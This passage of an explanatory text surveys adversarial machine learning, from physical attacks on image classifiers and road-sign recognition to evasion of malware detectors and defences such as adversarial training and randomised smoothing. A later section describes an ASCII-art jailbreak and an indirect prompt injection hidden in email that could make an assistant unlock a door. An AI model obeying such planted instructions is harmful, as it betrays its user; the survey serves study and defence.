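where each t is a random combination of changes such as rotation, scaling or brightness. At every step he draws a new batch of views and follows their average gradient. The logarithm punishes patterns that fail badly from any angle. A pattern that gives the target a probability of 0.99 in one view and 0.01 in another averages −2.31, while one that gives 0.5 in both averages −0.69 and wins. The researchers used this method to make the first 3D adversarial objects, including a turtle that a classifier took for a rifle.

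In *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues used printed glasses to attack face-recognition networks whose weights they knew, two of which they had trained to recognise members of their own team. Three of the researchers wore the frames. When any misidentification counted as success, they succeeded at least 80% of the time. Success rates varied far more when they tried to impersonate a specific person. One man passed as the actress Milla Jovovich in 87.87% of attempts, and a woman passed as a male colleague in 88%, but another man passed as the actor Clive Owen in only 16.13%. Eykholt and colleagues point out that the pose, distance and lighting hardly varied.

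Eykholt and colleagues chose road signs because they appear at many distances and angles to a passing car. They trained a classifier on 17 kinds of US road sign, with 91% accuracy, and tried to make it classify a stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit. To find where the classifier was most sensitive, they first let the change cover the whole sign, with a penalty that concentrated it in a few places. They then recomputed the change inside a mask over those places, shaped to look like graffiti or abstract art. They optimised the change to work on average across both real photographs and simulated views, and a term taken from Sharif and colleagues penalised colours that a printer can't reproduce.

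The attack placed black and white stickers on a real stop sign. The classifier labeled the sign "Speed Limit 45" from all 15 test positions, between 5 and 40 feet away, and in 84.8% of sampled frames filmed from a car moving at up to 20 mph. Some of the margins were narrow. From 5 feet at a 45° angle, the classifier gave "Speed Limit 45" a score of 0.37 and the stop sign 0.31. Stickers shaped like graffiti lettering worked from only two thirds of the positions.

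The researchers also cropped each picture to the sign by hand before giving it to the classifier. With a partly random crop, the attack's success rate fell to 70%. A car first has to find the sign in the scene, using a program called an object detector. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) cites a test in which these stickers did not fool the detectors of the time. Eykholt's team later extended the method to attack a detector.

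Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, replaced part of the picture with a conspicuous sticker instead of trying to hide the change. They optimized the sticker to work on average across many background images and positions, so the attacker doesn't need to know the scene. A network classified a picture of a banana on a table as a banana with 97% confidence, but as a toaster with 99% confidence once the sticker lay beside the banana. Brown and colleagues think this works because a classifier has to give one label to the whole picture, so it learns to detect the most prominent item. A picture of an actual toaster was much less effective than the sticker. Stickers computed on four networks also fooled a fifth network, but they had to be larger, and in a phone app they worked only when they filled much of the frame.

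### Current cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested three published attacks meant to hide traffic signs from cars. They computed the patterns on public models, then drove four cars of model years 2023 and 2024 past the altered signs at 5 mph on the roof of a car park. They tried 30 combinations of attack, substitute model, car and sign, with three runs each. Two combinations worked every time, both with stop signs and the same car, and the other 28 never worked. The success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transfer in the original papers.

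Wang and colleagues suggest that the cars' memory is one reason. Three of the four remembered a sign that they had seen for a single second, even after it had been out of sight for a minute, until they drove past its position. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment when the car might detect it, but an attack that makes a false sign appear has to work only once. If the car gets n chances and the attack succeeds at each with probability p, independently of the others, the overall rates are

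hiding: pⁿ; appearing: 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Over ten independent chances, a hiding attack that works 90% of the time per chance succeeds on all ten only 35% of the time, while an appearing attack that works 10% of the time per chance succeeds at least once 65% of the time.

Memory can't fully explain why the attacks failed, though, because the one car without it resisted every attack and the only car that any attack fooled had it. Poor transfer from the public models probably explains much of the failure.

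A year later, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried the easier task in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*. They used an image generator to design pictures resembling logos or street art that a car would classify as a road sign. They tested cars from two leading brands on a sunny afternoon, with ten runs per set-up, and a false 5 km/h limit or "Children Crossing" sign appeared on the display in 97% of runs. Two researchers worked on both studies, and Ma and colleagues moved the car between runs to clear its memory, as the earlier paper recommends. The gap between 6.67% and 97% is therefore probably due more to the kind of attack and how well it transferred than to looser testing.

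Their tests on public detection models showed the same contrast in transfer. An older attack that adjusted individual pixels fooled the detector it was built on 98.6% of the time, but averaged 17.0% across eight detectors. The new attack averaged 82.7%. The false stop sign worked 85.4% of the time in sunshine and 47.8% in the dark. In a survey of 121 people, 21% took the pictures for real signs and only 41% thought they were likely to appear in daily life, so many drivers might find them odd. The test on real cars recorded only what the display showed. The emergency stops happened in a simulator, in all ten runs.

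### Objects that must keep working

Changing one byte of a program can stop it from running, while an image remains valid after any small change to its pixels. A malware detector often works from a list of features, such as the file's size and the number of network connections the program opens. An attacker who follows the gradient might end up with changes that no real program can make, such as opening 2.7 connections or adding code while making the file smaller. Vassilev and colleagues cite two studies of network security that found attacks designed for images produce such impossible examples.

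Researchers deal with this in two main ways. They can build the rules into the search, so that when one feature changes, the features that depend on it change too, or they can edit the program itself and accept only edits that leave it working. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study that used the second approach to produce working Android malware that evades detection. Adding something harmless is usually safer than removing something the program needs, as it was for the spammers who padded their messages with honest-looking words.

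Sound is closer to images than to text, because the attacker can change a waveform by small amounts. Carlini and Wagner made recordings that sounded very similar to the originals but that a speech-recognition model transcribed as whatever text they chose.

Text is harder to attack because there is nothing halfway between "cat" and "dog". A language model turns each word into a list of numbers, and the attacker can compute which small change to those numbers would help most, but the changed numbers rarely match another word. The attacker has to search among real words and spellings for a change that keeps the meaning the same to a reader. Changing "safe" to "unsafe" adds only two letters but reverses the meaning, so a model that then changes its answer has made no mistake. A perturbation budget measured in letters or words is therefore a poor guide to whether an attack on text is fair.

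### Instructions as the attack

A chatbot acts on text as well as classifying it, so an attacker can change its behaviour by writing instructions. Tekeste and colleagues describe a shift in recent research from small input changes towards such attacks.

One result that Vassilev and colleagues discuss in their 2025 report still resembles an adversarial example. Researchers drew a forbidden word as a picture made of keyboard characters. The chatbot refused requests that contained the plain word, but gave the harmful information when they contained the drawing instead. The two requests mean the same thing, although almost none of their characters match.

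In prompt injection, the attacker's text competes with the instructions that the system's owner gave the model. The attacker may type the text himself or, in indirect prompt injection, hide it in something the model will read later. Suppose Anna uses an AI assistant that reads her email and can open the door for deliveries. The burglar sends her what looks like an ordinary advertisement, but it contains a line addressed to the assistant in white type on a white background. The assistant receives Anna's request and the burglar's line as one stretch of text, and nothing in that text reliably marks which part it should obey.

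The burglar doesn't need the model's weights for this attack, and perhaps doesn't need queries, because he can write the line in plain English. The damage depends mostly on what the assistant can do. In the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, indirect prompt injection can make a system unusable, corrupt its answers, or expose private data and connected services. An assistant that controls the lock could let the burglar in, while one that only summarises Anna's email could give her a false summary.

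## Evasion of products in use

A model inside a product usually works alongside other checks, such as lists of known malware, hand-written rules and human reviewers, and an attacker has to get past those as well. The best-documented cases come from security software, and in all of them the attackers were researchers. Criminals evade machine-learning systems too, but the public evidence suggests they use cruder methods.

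### Cylance antivirus, 2019 (researchers' test)

Cylance sold an antivirus product that used a neural network to score programs from −1,000 (malicious) to +1,000 (harmless). The network came with the product, so a customer could take it apart and study it. The Australian security firm Skylight Cyber reported in *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) that the score depended heavily on the text inside a program file, and that the network strongly favoured text from one popular legitimate program. Its researchers added some of that text to the end of malicious files, which left the malware's own code unchanged and still able to run. The score of one well-known hacking tool rose from −852 to 999.

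The researchers tried the method on 384 malicious files, and Cylance's model rated 88.54% of them harmless. The CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a public warning about the flaw, gives the researchers' figure as about 85% and says Cylance measured 50% in its own tests. The warning doesn't explain the gap but concludes that the attack would take little effort at either rate.

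Skylight published its method on July 18, 2019 without first telling Cylance, according to *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'* (Loeb, 2019). Cylance disputed Skylight's description of the method as a "universal bypass", SC Media reported, and sent customers an automatic update on July 21. The update added checks for tampering, changed the model to detect when a few features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. Cylance called the flaw fully fixed. The CERT Coordination Center expected the update to stop this particular text, but thought the remaining features would almost certainly still let an attacker evade detection. In September, Skylight said the attack still worked on the home edition and that it had been unable to check Cylance's claim to have fixed the business edition.

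### Gmail's file-type model, 2025 (researchers' test)

Running the most thorough malware scanners on every email attachment would be too slow and expensive, so Gmail scans attachments in stages. It first looks for signs of known malware. Then a neural network called Magika, along with some simpler tools, identifies the file's type and sends it to a scanner that specialises in that type. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) attacked this file-type identification stage in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*. If Magika misclassifies a malicious PDF as a Windows program, the PDF goes to the wrong scanner, so the attacker doesn't have to evade the PDF scanner.

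Most of the researchers worked at Google or Google DeepMind, and they had Gmail's permission in advance. Google had published Magika's weights, and Gmail was using the same ones, so the researchers could compute gradients. Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of a file, from the beginning, middle and end. The researchers used the gradient to find the bytes that mattered most, tried different values for them, and kept the change that raised the loss most. They altered only bytes that the file didn't need, such as those in comments, so it would still open and do its damage.

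On seven common file types, changing 13 bytes fooled Magika 90% of the time. That is less than 1% of what the model reads, and a far smaller share of most files. The 90% rate is for Magika alone. The researchers demonstrated the attack on Gmail as a whole with one malicious PDF, which reached a second account they controlled. They had to remove ".pdf" from its name, because Gmail also uses file names to choose a scanner, and they picked a PDF that popular antivirus programs already missed. A file without an extension may not open on the recipient's computer, although this one opened on a version of Linux.

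Google could have kept the published model and trained a private one for Gmail. In the researchers' tests, this cut the success rate of a 10-byte attack from about 90% to 35%, but an attacker could regain most of that difference by training several substitutes and attacking them together. Google instead adopted a fix that scrambles the bytes with a secret key before the model reads them. It uses one round of AES, a standard encryption method that normally runs for many rounds. A small change to the file then becomes a larger change in what the model reads, and the attacker can't predict it without the key. Against this version, an attacker who trained 512 substitutes and changed 50 bytes succeeded 20% of the time. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could still succeed by obtaining both the weights and the key, or by changing a great many bytes.

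### Cases in the MITRE ATLAS catalogue (researchers' tests)

MITRE, a US non-profit organisation, runs ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) reports 33 case studies and introduces three grades of evidence for attack techniques. A technique is "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in an exercise on a realistic system, and "realized" if a real attacker has used it in an incident. ATLAS labels the cases below as exercises, and the original accounts of the first two make more modest claims than its summaries.

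Researchers at Silent Break Security attacked Proofpoint's email filter for businesses, which wrote spam scores into the hidden part of messages. According to PromptRiskDB's *ProofPoint Evasion*, which reproduces the ATLAS record, the researchers collected these scores, trained a copy of the model on them, and used the copy to find words that raised or lowered the score. They then wrote malicious emails that scored well on the real system and so bypassed it.

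Proofpoint, the vendor, disagreed in its *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020). It explained that the researchers had copied an intermediate score, which the product doesn't use directly to block spam, and that the engine involved doesn't look for viruses. Most customers also ran a second engine that adapts to each recipient. Proofpoint rated the flaw 3.7 out of 10 for severity and recommended settings that keep the scores from reaching outsiders. The company had an interest in playing the problem down, but nobody has published a success rate that would settle the disagreement.

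Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, tested attacks on a neural network that its researchers built to be "similar to" the one in its product. The ATLAS summary and the introduction to Kaspersky's article both describe the test as an attack on one of the company's own models. The researchers trained the network on about 300 million files and set it to raise no more than one false alarm per 100,000 harmless files. At that setting, it caught about 60% of malware. A gradient attack that added new sections to each file without changing the existing ones then hid about 89% of the malicious files. Attacks computed on substitute models did about as well. Kaspersky says that fooling the network wouldn't by itself get malware past its products, which combine several kinds of detection and pass doubtful cases to human analysts, but it didn't test that claim in the article.

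Another record, also reproduced by PromptRiskDB, describes an attack on Microsoft's Azure cloud service by a red team, a group that attacks its own organisation's systems to test them. The team first broke into the network by ordinary means, using a valid account, and took the model file and its training data. It then used the model's gradients to compute adversarial inputs offline and sent them to the live service. Smith and Ingram's point applies here, since an intruder who can already take the model file may have easier ways to do harm.

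### Criminal attacks

As of 2026, there seems to be no publicly confirmed case of a criminal getting past a product with a computed adversarial example. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, found none in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI harm reports. Nasr and colleagues wrote in 2025 that there were "very few cases" of harmful gradient attacks on real systems. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), on network intrusion detection, says there is no concrete evidence of such attacks in its field, but it relies on Apruzzese's earlier work rather than a new search.

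Criminals do get past models in other ways. The people who tried to fool ID.me's identity checks in 2020 used masks, images and deepfakes. A security company gave Apruzzese and colleagues about 9,000 phishing pages (fake web pages set up to steal passwords) from July 2022. Experts had to check these pages by hand because the company's deep-learning detector was unsure about them. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers examined a small number of the others and found tricks that had been known for decades.

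*Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024) cites the same pages as evidence that real attackers are turning to adversarial machine learning, though it acknowledges that these attackers rely on their knowledge of phishing instead of the usual research methods. Much of this disagreement is about whether "adversarial machine learning" covers any deliberate attempt to fool a model. The paper also says that the pages "evaded" the detector, which goes further than the original account, because a page that the detector sends to an expert hasn't got through yet.

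### How realistic the research is

Apruzzese and colleagues argue that attackers choose the method that works with the least effort, and that researchers measure this effort badly. In a 2021 contest, teams had to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied only on what they knew about phishing. A criminal who cares about time might well prefer the third-placed team's approach, although it would rank lower in a study that counted queries.

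Real systems also give attackers less feedback. Facebook's spam filter has several layers, each combining machine learning with other techniques. The first layers are meant to block bulk attempts such as repeated queries. The filter's response is also delayed, so a spammer can't easily tell which message caused it. But extra layers may add little protection if they are weak. Google Chrome's phishing-page detector used two classifiers, and Miao (2023) found that a technique published against an older version still fooled one of them.

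In *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argue that reviewers expect a defence to withstand an attacker who knows everything, but rarely ask how an attacker would come to know it. Their example is a published attack in which a hospital employee hides improper access to patient records from a model that looks for unusual behaviour. The employee needs the model's weights. Even in the version with partial knowledge, he also needs to know about 24,749 of the week's record requests, while a doctor who worked every day that week would see about 140 patients. The comparison is rough, since one patient may account for several requests and the employee can watch colleagues, but these factors are unlikely to close the gap. Anyone with that much access to the security system could probably bypass the model altogether.

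The survey by Grosse and colleagues partly supports the complaint with its findings on access and query budgets. It also found that company data often have fewer features than research data sets, which might weaken some gradient attacks, because in the linear example the attacker's advantage came from adding up thousands of tiny changes. But the survey found that all six attack types it studied, including evasion, were relevant to some systems in use, and the researchers cite earlier work in which practitioners reported evasion in the wild.

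If attacks are rare, protecting the model itself may not be worth the cost. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, put this as a formula. Let A be the accuracy of an ordinary model, z the accuracy lost by making it robust, and p the share of inputs that are attacks. Suppose that every attack beats the ordinary model, that the robust model handles attacks as well as any other input, and that all mistakes cost the same. The robust model is then better only if

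z < A · p.

In the Gmail study, training the model on files with up to 10 altered bytes lowered its accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to 97%. By this formula, the loss would be worth it only if at least 2% of all files were attacks. But some mistakes do more harm than others, as Raff and colleagues accept. If one file in 10,000 were an attack, the robust model would still be worth using if missing an attack did more than about 200 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake. That seems plausible for malware that could shut down a company, so the case against robust models is weaker for security products than for most other software.

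The harder problem is that nobody outside the companies knows p. The AI Incident Database contains only attacks that somebody noticed and reported. When a file fools an antivirus model, the model classifies it as harmless, and a company that finds out later has reasons to keep quiet. The phishing sample has a similar gap, because it contains only pages that the detector could not classify confidently. It would have missed an attack like the one by Biggio and colleagues, which pushes the score as far towards "harmless" as it can. Near the end of the slides for the 2023 talk, Apruzzese answered the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)".

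The lack of public cases is probably stronger evidence of rarity for some attacks than for others. Security companies collect malware and can re-examine the same file years later, so if criminals often added bytes computed to fool a detector, somebody would probably have noticed by now. Signs that someone fooled a fraud or spam filter mostly stay inside one company, so the lack of public cases there is much weaker evidence.

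Gradient attacks can also be the easier option. Nasr and colleagues give the Gmail attack as an example, because hiding malware from a specialised scanner is normally laborious, while misleading Magika took 13 bytes. The attack was easy largely because Google had published the weights that Gmail used, which was no longer the case after the fix.

Criminals may not need to compute an attack themselves if they can copy one that somebody else has found. Skylight's added text worked on most malicious files without being adapted to each one. The firm published it in September 2019, when, by its own account, the home edition was still vulnerable. Not every model has a shortcut like this. Kaspersky built a single section meant to make any malicious file look harmless to its network, but the section worked on only 17% of malicious files.

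## Defences against evasion and how they are tested

After researchers attacked their products, Cylance removed the features that were easiest to manipulate and Google put a secret key in front of Magika. Each fix addressed one known attack. Researchers have also tried to build models that stay correct under any change to the input within a stated limit, and most of the best results come from adversarial training.

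### Training on attacked images

Ordinary training looks for weights w that make the average loss small on the training pictures. Adversarial training looks for weights that make it small after an attacker has done his worst to every picture:

minimise over w the average over (x, y) of [ maximum over |δᵢ| ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y) ].

The maximum inside the brackets is the attacker's problem with the weights held fixed, and the minimum outside is training. In practice the two alternate. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) follow a typical recipe for CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*:

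1. Take a batch of pictures and run projected gradient descent on each one against the current weights, with ten steps of 2/255 and a budget of 8/255.
2. Keep the original labels. An altered photograph of a horse still counts as a horse.
3. Compute the weights' slopes on the altered pictures and move the weights to lower the loss there.
4. Repeat with the next batch. The weights have changed, so the attack has to start again from scratch.

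Step 3 treats the altered pictures as fixed, although a slight change in the weights would change the attacks slightly. Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation, permits this shortcut if the attack has found the true maximum. Projected gradient descent finds only an approximate one, so a network trained on a weak attack may learn to resist that attack and little else.

For the linear classifier used earlier, the maximum has an exact answer. The attacker takes ε times the sum of the weight sizes off the score, so training works on

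score − ε · (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|).

The evidence an input adds and the effect an attacker can have by shifting it are both proportional to the input's weight. If the input typically differs between the classes by less than the attacker can shift it, the attacker's effect outweighs the evidence, and training pushes the weight towards zero. In the earlier made-up example, training would drop the faint second measurement, which would lower clean accuracy from 98% to 84%.

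The drop in clean accuracy therefore comes from the method itself, at least when the faint details predict the label. Many recipes try to limit the drop with a variant called TRADES, which minimizes the sum of the ordinary loss on the clean picture and a penalty on the largest gap between the model's outputs for the clean and altered versions. The designer uses a multiplier on the penalty to set how much clean accuracy to give up.

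The method also uses far more computation, because every step of the inner attack needs its own pass through the network. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a training step with a ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

### The best results so far

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks image classifiers by their accuracy under a standard set of attacks called AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10 with a max-norm budget of 8/255, progress looks like this:

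| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.8% | 0.0% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| Best on the leaderboard in late 2020 | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| Best on the leaderboard in mid-2026 | 93.6% | 75.3% |

The last row comes from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which analyses all 186 adversarially trained models on the leaderboard. The newest of these models dates from 2024. An attacker who knows the weights can still fool the best listed model on about one picture in four.

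For ImageNet the usual budget is 4/255, half as large, and the top listed model has 62.12% accuracy under attack and 78.80% on clean pictures. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports 71.0% and 83.9% with the same attacks and budget, but its model is not on the list Bunzel analysed.

Both leaders on the list use the method from *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024), which adds a filter inside an adversarially trained network. When an internal value is close to its average over the training set, the filter replaces it with that average, so small variations around the average no longer reach the next layer. The paper reports that this hardly reduces accuracy on clean inputs.

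Robust accuracy figures hold only for the stated perturbation budget. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports AutoAttack results for a small network architecture trained on CIFAR-10 with a ten-step attack. Its accuracy was 47% at a budget of 8/255, 22% at 16/255 and 11% at 32/255. Random guessing would get 10%.

Papers on robust models usually leave out how well an ordinary model does on the same task, so Bunzel looked up published figures. On ImageNet, robust models scored on average 8.5 percentage points lower on clean images than ordinary models of the same design. The difference on CIFAR-10 was 7.6 points, though Bunzel had to compare more than half of those models with a related design.

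Whether this price is worth paying depends on how common attacks are. The formula by Raff and colleagues assumes that a robust model handles attacks as well as it handles other inputs, which is too generous here, because the average ImageNet model on the leaderboard got only 46.7% right under attack. Suppose that an ordinary model gets every attacked picture wrong and that all mistakes cost the same. If p is the share of inputs that are attacks, the robust model comes out ahead when

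46.7 · p > 8.5 · (1 − p),

which means that more than about 15% of inputs must be attacks. Few systems face anything like that, so adversarial training makes sense mainly where a successful attack does much more harm than an ordinary mistake.

### What more data and larger models buy

*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* gives the clearest evidence on ImageNet. With only the standard 1.3 million training images, the middle of three network sizes had two points more robust accuracy than the smallest, and the largest did no better than the middle one. With about 13 million images and a longer training schedule, the largest did better than the other two. The paper's record model has a billion parameters and trained on more than a billion images, using about 15 times as much computation as the previous best. This was feasible because most of the training used smaller images and a two-step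 attack, with a short final stage on larger images and a three-step attack.

The record model had trained only against max-norm changes, but it also resisted changes measured by other norms better than earlier models did. This suggests that adversarial training can teach resistance to more than the exact attack used. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) found a limit to this in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*. Networks they trained on pictures overlaid with coloured geometric masks learned to cope with new shapes but not with new colours.

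Zimmerli and colleagues also compared 36 existing models under attacks that made visible changes of any size, without access to the models' weights. Attack success was 3.2 points lower with ten times more training data and 13.4 points lower with ten times more parameters. The models trained on more data also tended to be larger, so the two effects are hard to separate.

Bartoldson and colleagues studied how far scaling up could improve robustness on CIFAR-10. They trained many networks on up to 100 million computer-generated images each, fitted curves to the results, then used them to design a model that set a new record with 500 million images. The curves level off at about 90% robust accuracy. Getting near that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or by their estimate 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of the time.

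The team suspected that some altered pictures no longer show what their label says. Three members looked at the 2,629 test pictures that the record model got wrong under AutoAttack. Assuming people would get all the other pictures right, their average accuracy on the whole set was 90.46%, close to where the curves level off. The team judged 727 of the 2,629 pictures invalid, some because the attack had made them recognisable as something else. Excluding those 727 raises the model's score from 73.71% to 79.49%.

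Three people from one laboratory are a small sample, and their score may match the curves partly by luck. But the invalid pictures are still a problem for the benchmark, because no model should get them "right". A score of 75% is therefore somewhat closer to human performance than it looks.

### Defences that hide the gradient

Adversarial training is slow and reduces accuracy, so researchers have proposed hundreds of alternatives. Many looked strong because they made the attack used to test them fail, even though adversarial examples that fooled the model still existed.

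Suppose the maker of the linear classifier rounds every pixel to the nearest multiple of 8, on the 0 to 255 scale, before passing the picture to the classifier. A tiny change to a pixel now usually has no effect on the output, so the slope for that pixel is zero. Projected gradient descent multiplies its step by the sign of the slope, which is also zero, so the picture stays as it started. The measured robust accuracy is therefore close to the clean accuracy.

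An attacker who understands the defence uses the classifier without the rounding to compute the change, then shifts each pixel by 8 levels. A value of 98, which rounded to 96, becomes 106 and rounds to 104. The rounded value also shifts by 8, so the score falls by 1.93, as before.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine published defences in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) and found that seven relied on making the model's gradient, or slope, hard for attackers to use. Some left no usable slope, some added randomness that made the slope noisy, and others ran the input through so many steps that the slope vanished or exploded. The paper's new attacks beat six of the seven completely and one partly.

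Two checks can reveal a hidden gradient. A black-box attack should not succeed more often than a white-box attack on the same model, since the white-box attacker knows strictly more. An attack with a budget large enough to turn every image grey should always succeed. If either check fails, the attack used in the test was probably broken.

### AutoAttack and adaptive tests

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack in 2020 to remove the settings that a careless or hopeful tester can get wrong. It runs four attacks, and a picture counts as correctly classified only if it survives all of them:

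- a version of projected gradient descent that adjusts its own step size, applied to the ordinary training loss;
- the same method aimed at particular wrong labels, with a different loss;
- a search for the smallest change that crosses a decision boundary;
- Square Attack, which uses only the model's scores and needs no gradient.

AutoAttack's loss counters one simple way to hide a gradient, which is to multiply every raw score by a large number. The burglar's photograph has raw scores of 7 for a stranger, 3 for Anna and 1 for Ben. Multiplying them all by 100 doesn't change the label, but it brings the probability for "stranger" so close to 1 that a computer rounds the slope of the ordinary loss to zero. AutoAttack's loss divides the lead of the correct label by the difference between the highest and third-highest scores, so the multiplication cancels out. The original scores give (7 − 3)/(7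 − 1), or about 0.67, and the multiplied scores give (700 − 300)/(700 − 100), which is the same.

As Talluri recounts, Croce and Hein re-tested more than 50 published models and found lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported in all but one case, often by more than ten points. The late-2020 RobustBench table includes four published defences that had robust accuracy below 2%. One of them had 93.79% clean accuracy and 0.26% robust accuracy.

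People can design defences to pass a fixed test, so RobustBench admits only models that have usable gradients, contain no randomness and run no optimisation while classifying. Its maintainers argue that a fixed test is accurate enough for these models, and that adaptive tests, which are tailored to each defence, are better but take too long to run on every model. They also invite outside researchers to submit adaptive attacks on listed models, and the leaderboard shows the lowest accuracy found for each model.

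An adaptive tester starts by writing down everything the defended system computes, then chooses a loss that reflects all of it. If a detector D screens for altered pictures, for instance, the attack has to fool both parts at once:

maximise L(x + δ, y) − λ · D(x + δ),

where λ sets how much weight the attack gives to staying unnoticed. A test that attacks the classifier and afterwards checks whether the detector noticed will make the pair look much safer than it is.

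Diffusion purification adds noise to a picture, then uses an image generator to clean it up, to try to remove the attacker's change. According to Talluri, Kassis and colleagues found in 2025 that earlier tests had computed the gradient through the generator incorrectly and had used too few random draws. With both errors corrected, the reported robustness collapsed, even when the system cleaned each picture several times and took a majority vote. Adversarial training can also appear more robust than it is. TRADES, one such method, can hide gradients under some training settings, and one newer attack did better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models.

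MeanSparse deserves the same scrutiny because its output doesn't respond to the input inside the band that its filter blocks. The slope there is zero, which can defeat attacks that rely on slopes. Its 75.3% robust accuracy may still be correct, since Square Attack doesn't use slopes, but an independent adaptive attack would be better evidence than another run of the standard test.

### Defences for language models

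The same mistake has turned up in defences against prompt injection and against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its own rules. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) re-tested 12 recent defences with attacks adapted to each. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original evaluations had reported success rates close to zero for the majority.

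The original tests had mostly used fixed collections of known attack prompts, or automated searches that took no account of the defence. A defence can learn to recognise the prompts in a fixed collection without being able to stop new ones. Text also has no agreed limit on the attacker's changes, like the 8/255 used for images, so a tester can't claim to have searched everything the attacker is allowed to do. A reported attack success rate near zero is therefore weak evidence that the defence works, unless the tester also explains how hard they tried to get round that particular defence.

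Adaptive tests need skilled people, which is one reason they are rare. Talluri reports that Carlini and colleagues tested in 2025 whether AI agents could do the work. The agents broke as many as 75% of defences written as tidy exercises, but at most 21% of those in researchers' real code. Models have improved a lot since then, so the 21% figure is probably out of date.

### Randomised smoothing

A certificate avoids this contest because it is a mathematical proof that no change to the input within a certain distance can alter the model's answer. Randomised smoothing is the best-known way to get one for large networks. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter worked out its exact guarantee in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019).

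The smoothed classifier makes many copies of the picture, adds random noise to every value in each copy, and outputs whichever label the network gives most often. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If the top label has probability p₁ under this noise and the runner-up has p₂, the answer can't change within an L2 distance of

R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂) ).

Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It is 1.28 for a probability of 0.9 and −1.28 for 0.1. With σ = 0.5, the radius is

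R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.64.

To see where this comes from, suppose the attacker moves the picture by a distance d. The cloud of noisy copies moves with it, by d/σ standard deviations. The top label's probability falls most if the boundary is flat and at right angles to the move. In that case, the probability falls from Φ(1.28) to Φ(1.28 − d/σ), and the runner-up's rises by the same amount. The two probabilities meet at one half when d/σ = 1.28, which gives d = 0.64 for σ = 0.5.

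This proof doesn't cover the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 per value. Changing all 3,072 values by that much gives an L2 length of about 1.74, well beyond the certified 0.64. If every value can change, the certificate only covers changes of up to about 3/255 each. Certifying 1.74 with the same probabilities would take a σ of about 1.36, which is more than the whole range from black to white. If σ stays at 0.5, the network would have to give the same label to about 99.975% of the noisy copies.

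The mismatch is worse on larger pictures. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet test pictures at an L2 radius of 0.5, but changing every value of a 224 × 224 colour picture by 4/255 gives a change with an L2 length of about 6.1.

The guarantee has other limits. It ensures that the label will not change, even if that label is wrong. Nobody can compute p₁ exactly for a deep network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each picture and accepted a 0.1% chance of error. Processing that many copies is too slow for a door lock that has to answer within a second, though a prediction without a certificate needs far fewer.

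Some researchers think that most users don't need a worst-case guarantee. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures the probability that a model stays correct when its input is changed at random, and compares 229 models on both this measure and worst-case robustness. Adversarial training usually improved both, while methods aimed at random changes kept more accuracy on unaltered inputs but did worse against attackers. The random measure suits accidental changes, such as dirt on a camera lens, but is a poor guide to how a model will perform against attackers, who choose their changes deliberately.

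### Protection around the model

Since no model resists every attack, owners also have to limit what an attacker can do with a model. The easiest way is to reveal less information. Black-box attacks need far more queries when the attacker sees only labels, so they take much longer against a service that hides its scores.

Limiting attempts helps for the same reason. If Anna's lock shuts for an hour after five refusals, an attacker gets at most 120 refusals a day, and an attack that needs thousands of attempts would take weeks. Online services are harder to protect, because an attacker with 1,000 accounts and ten attempts on each gets 10,000 queries. Limits also do little against transfer attacks, because the attacker develops the attack on a substitute model and may need only one attempt on the real system.

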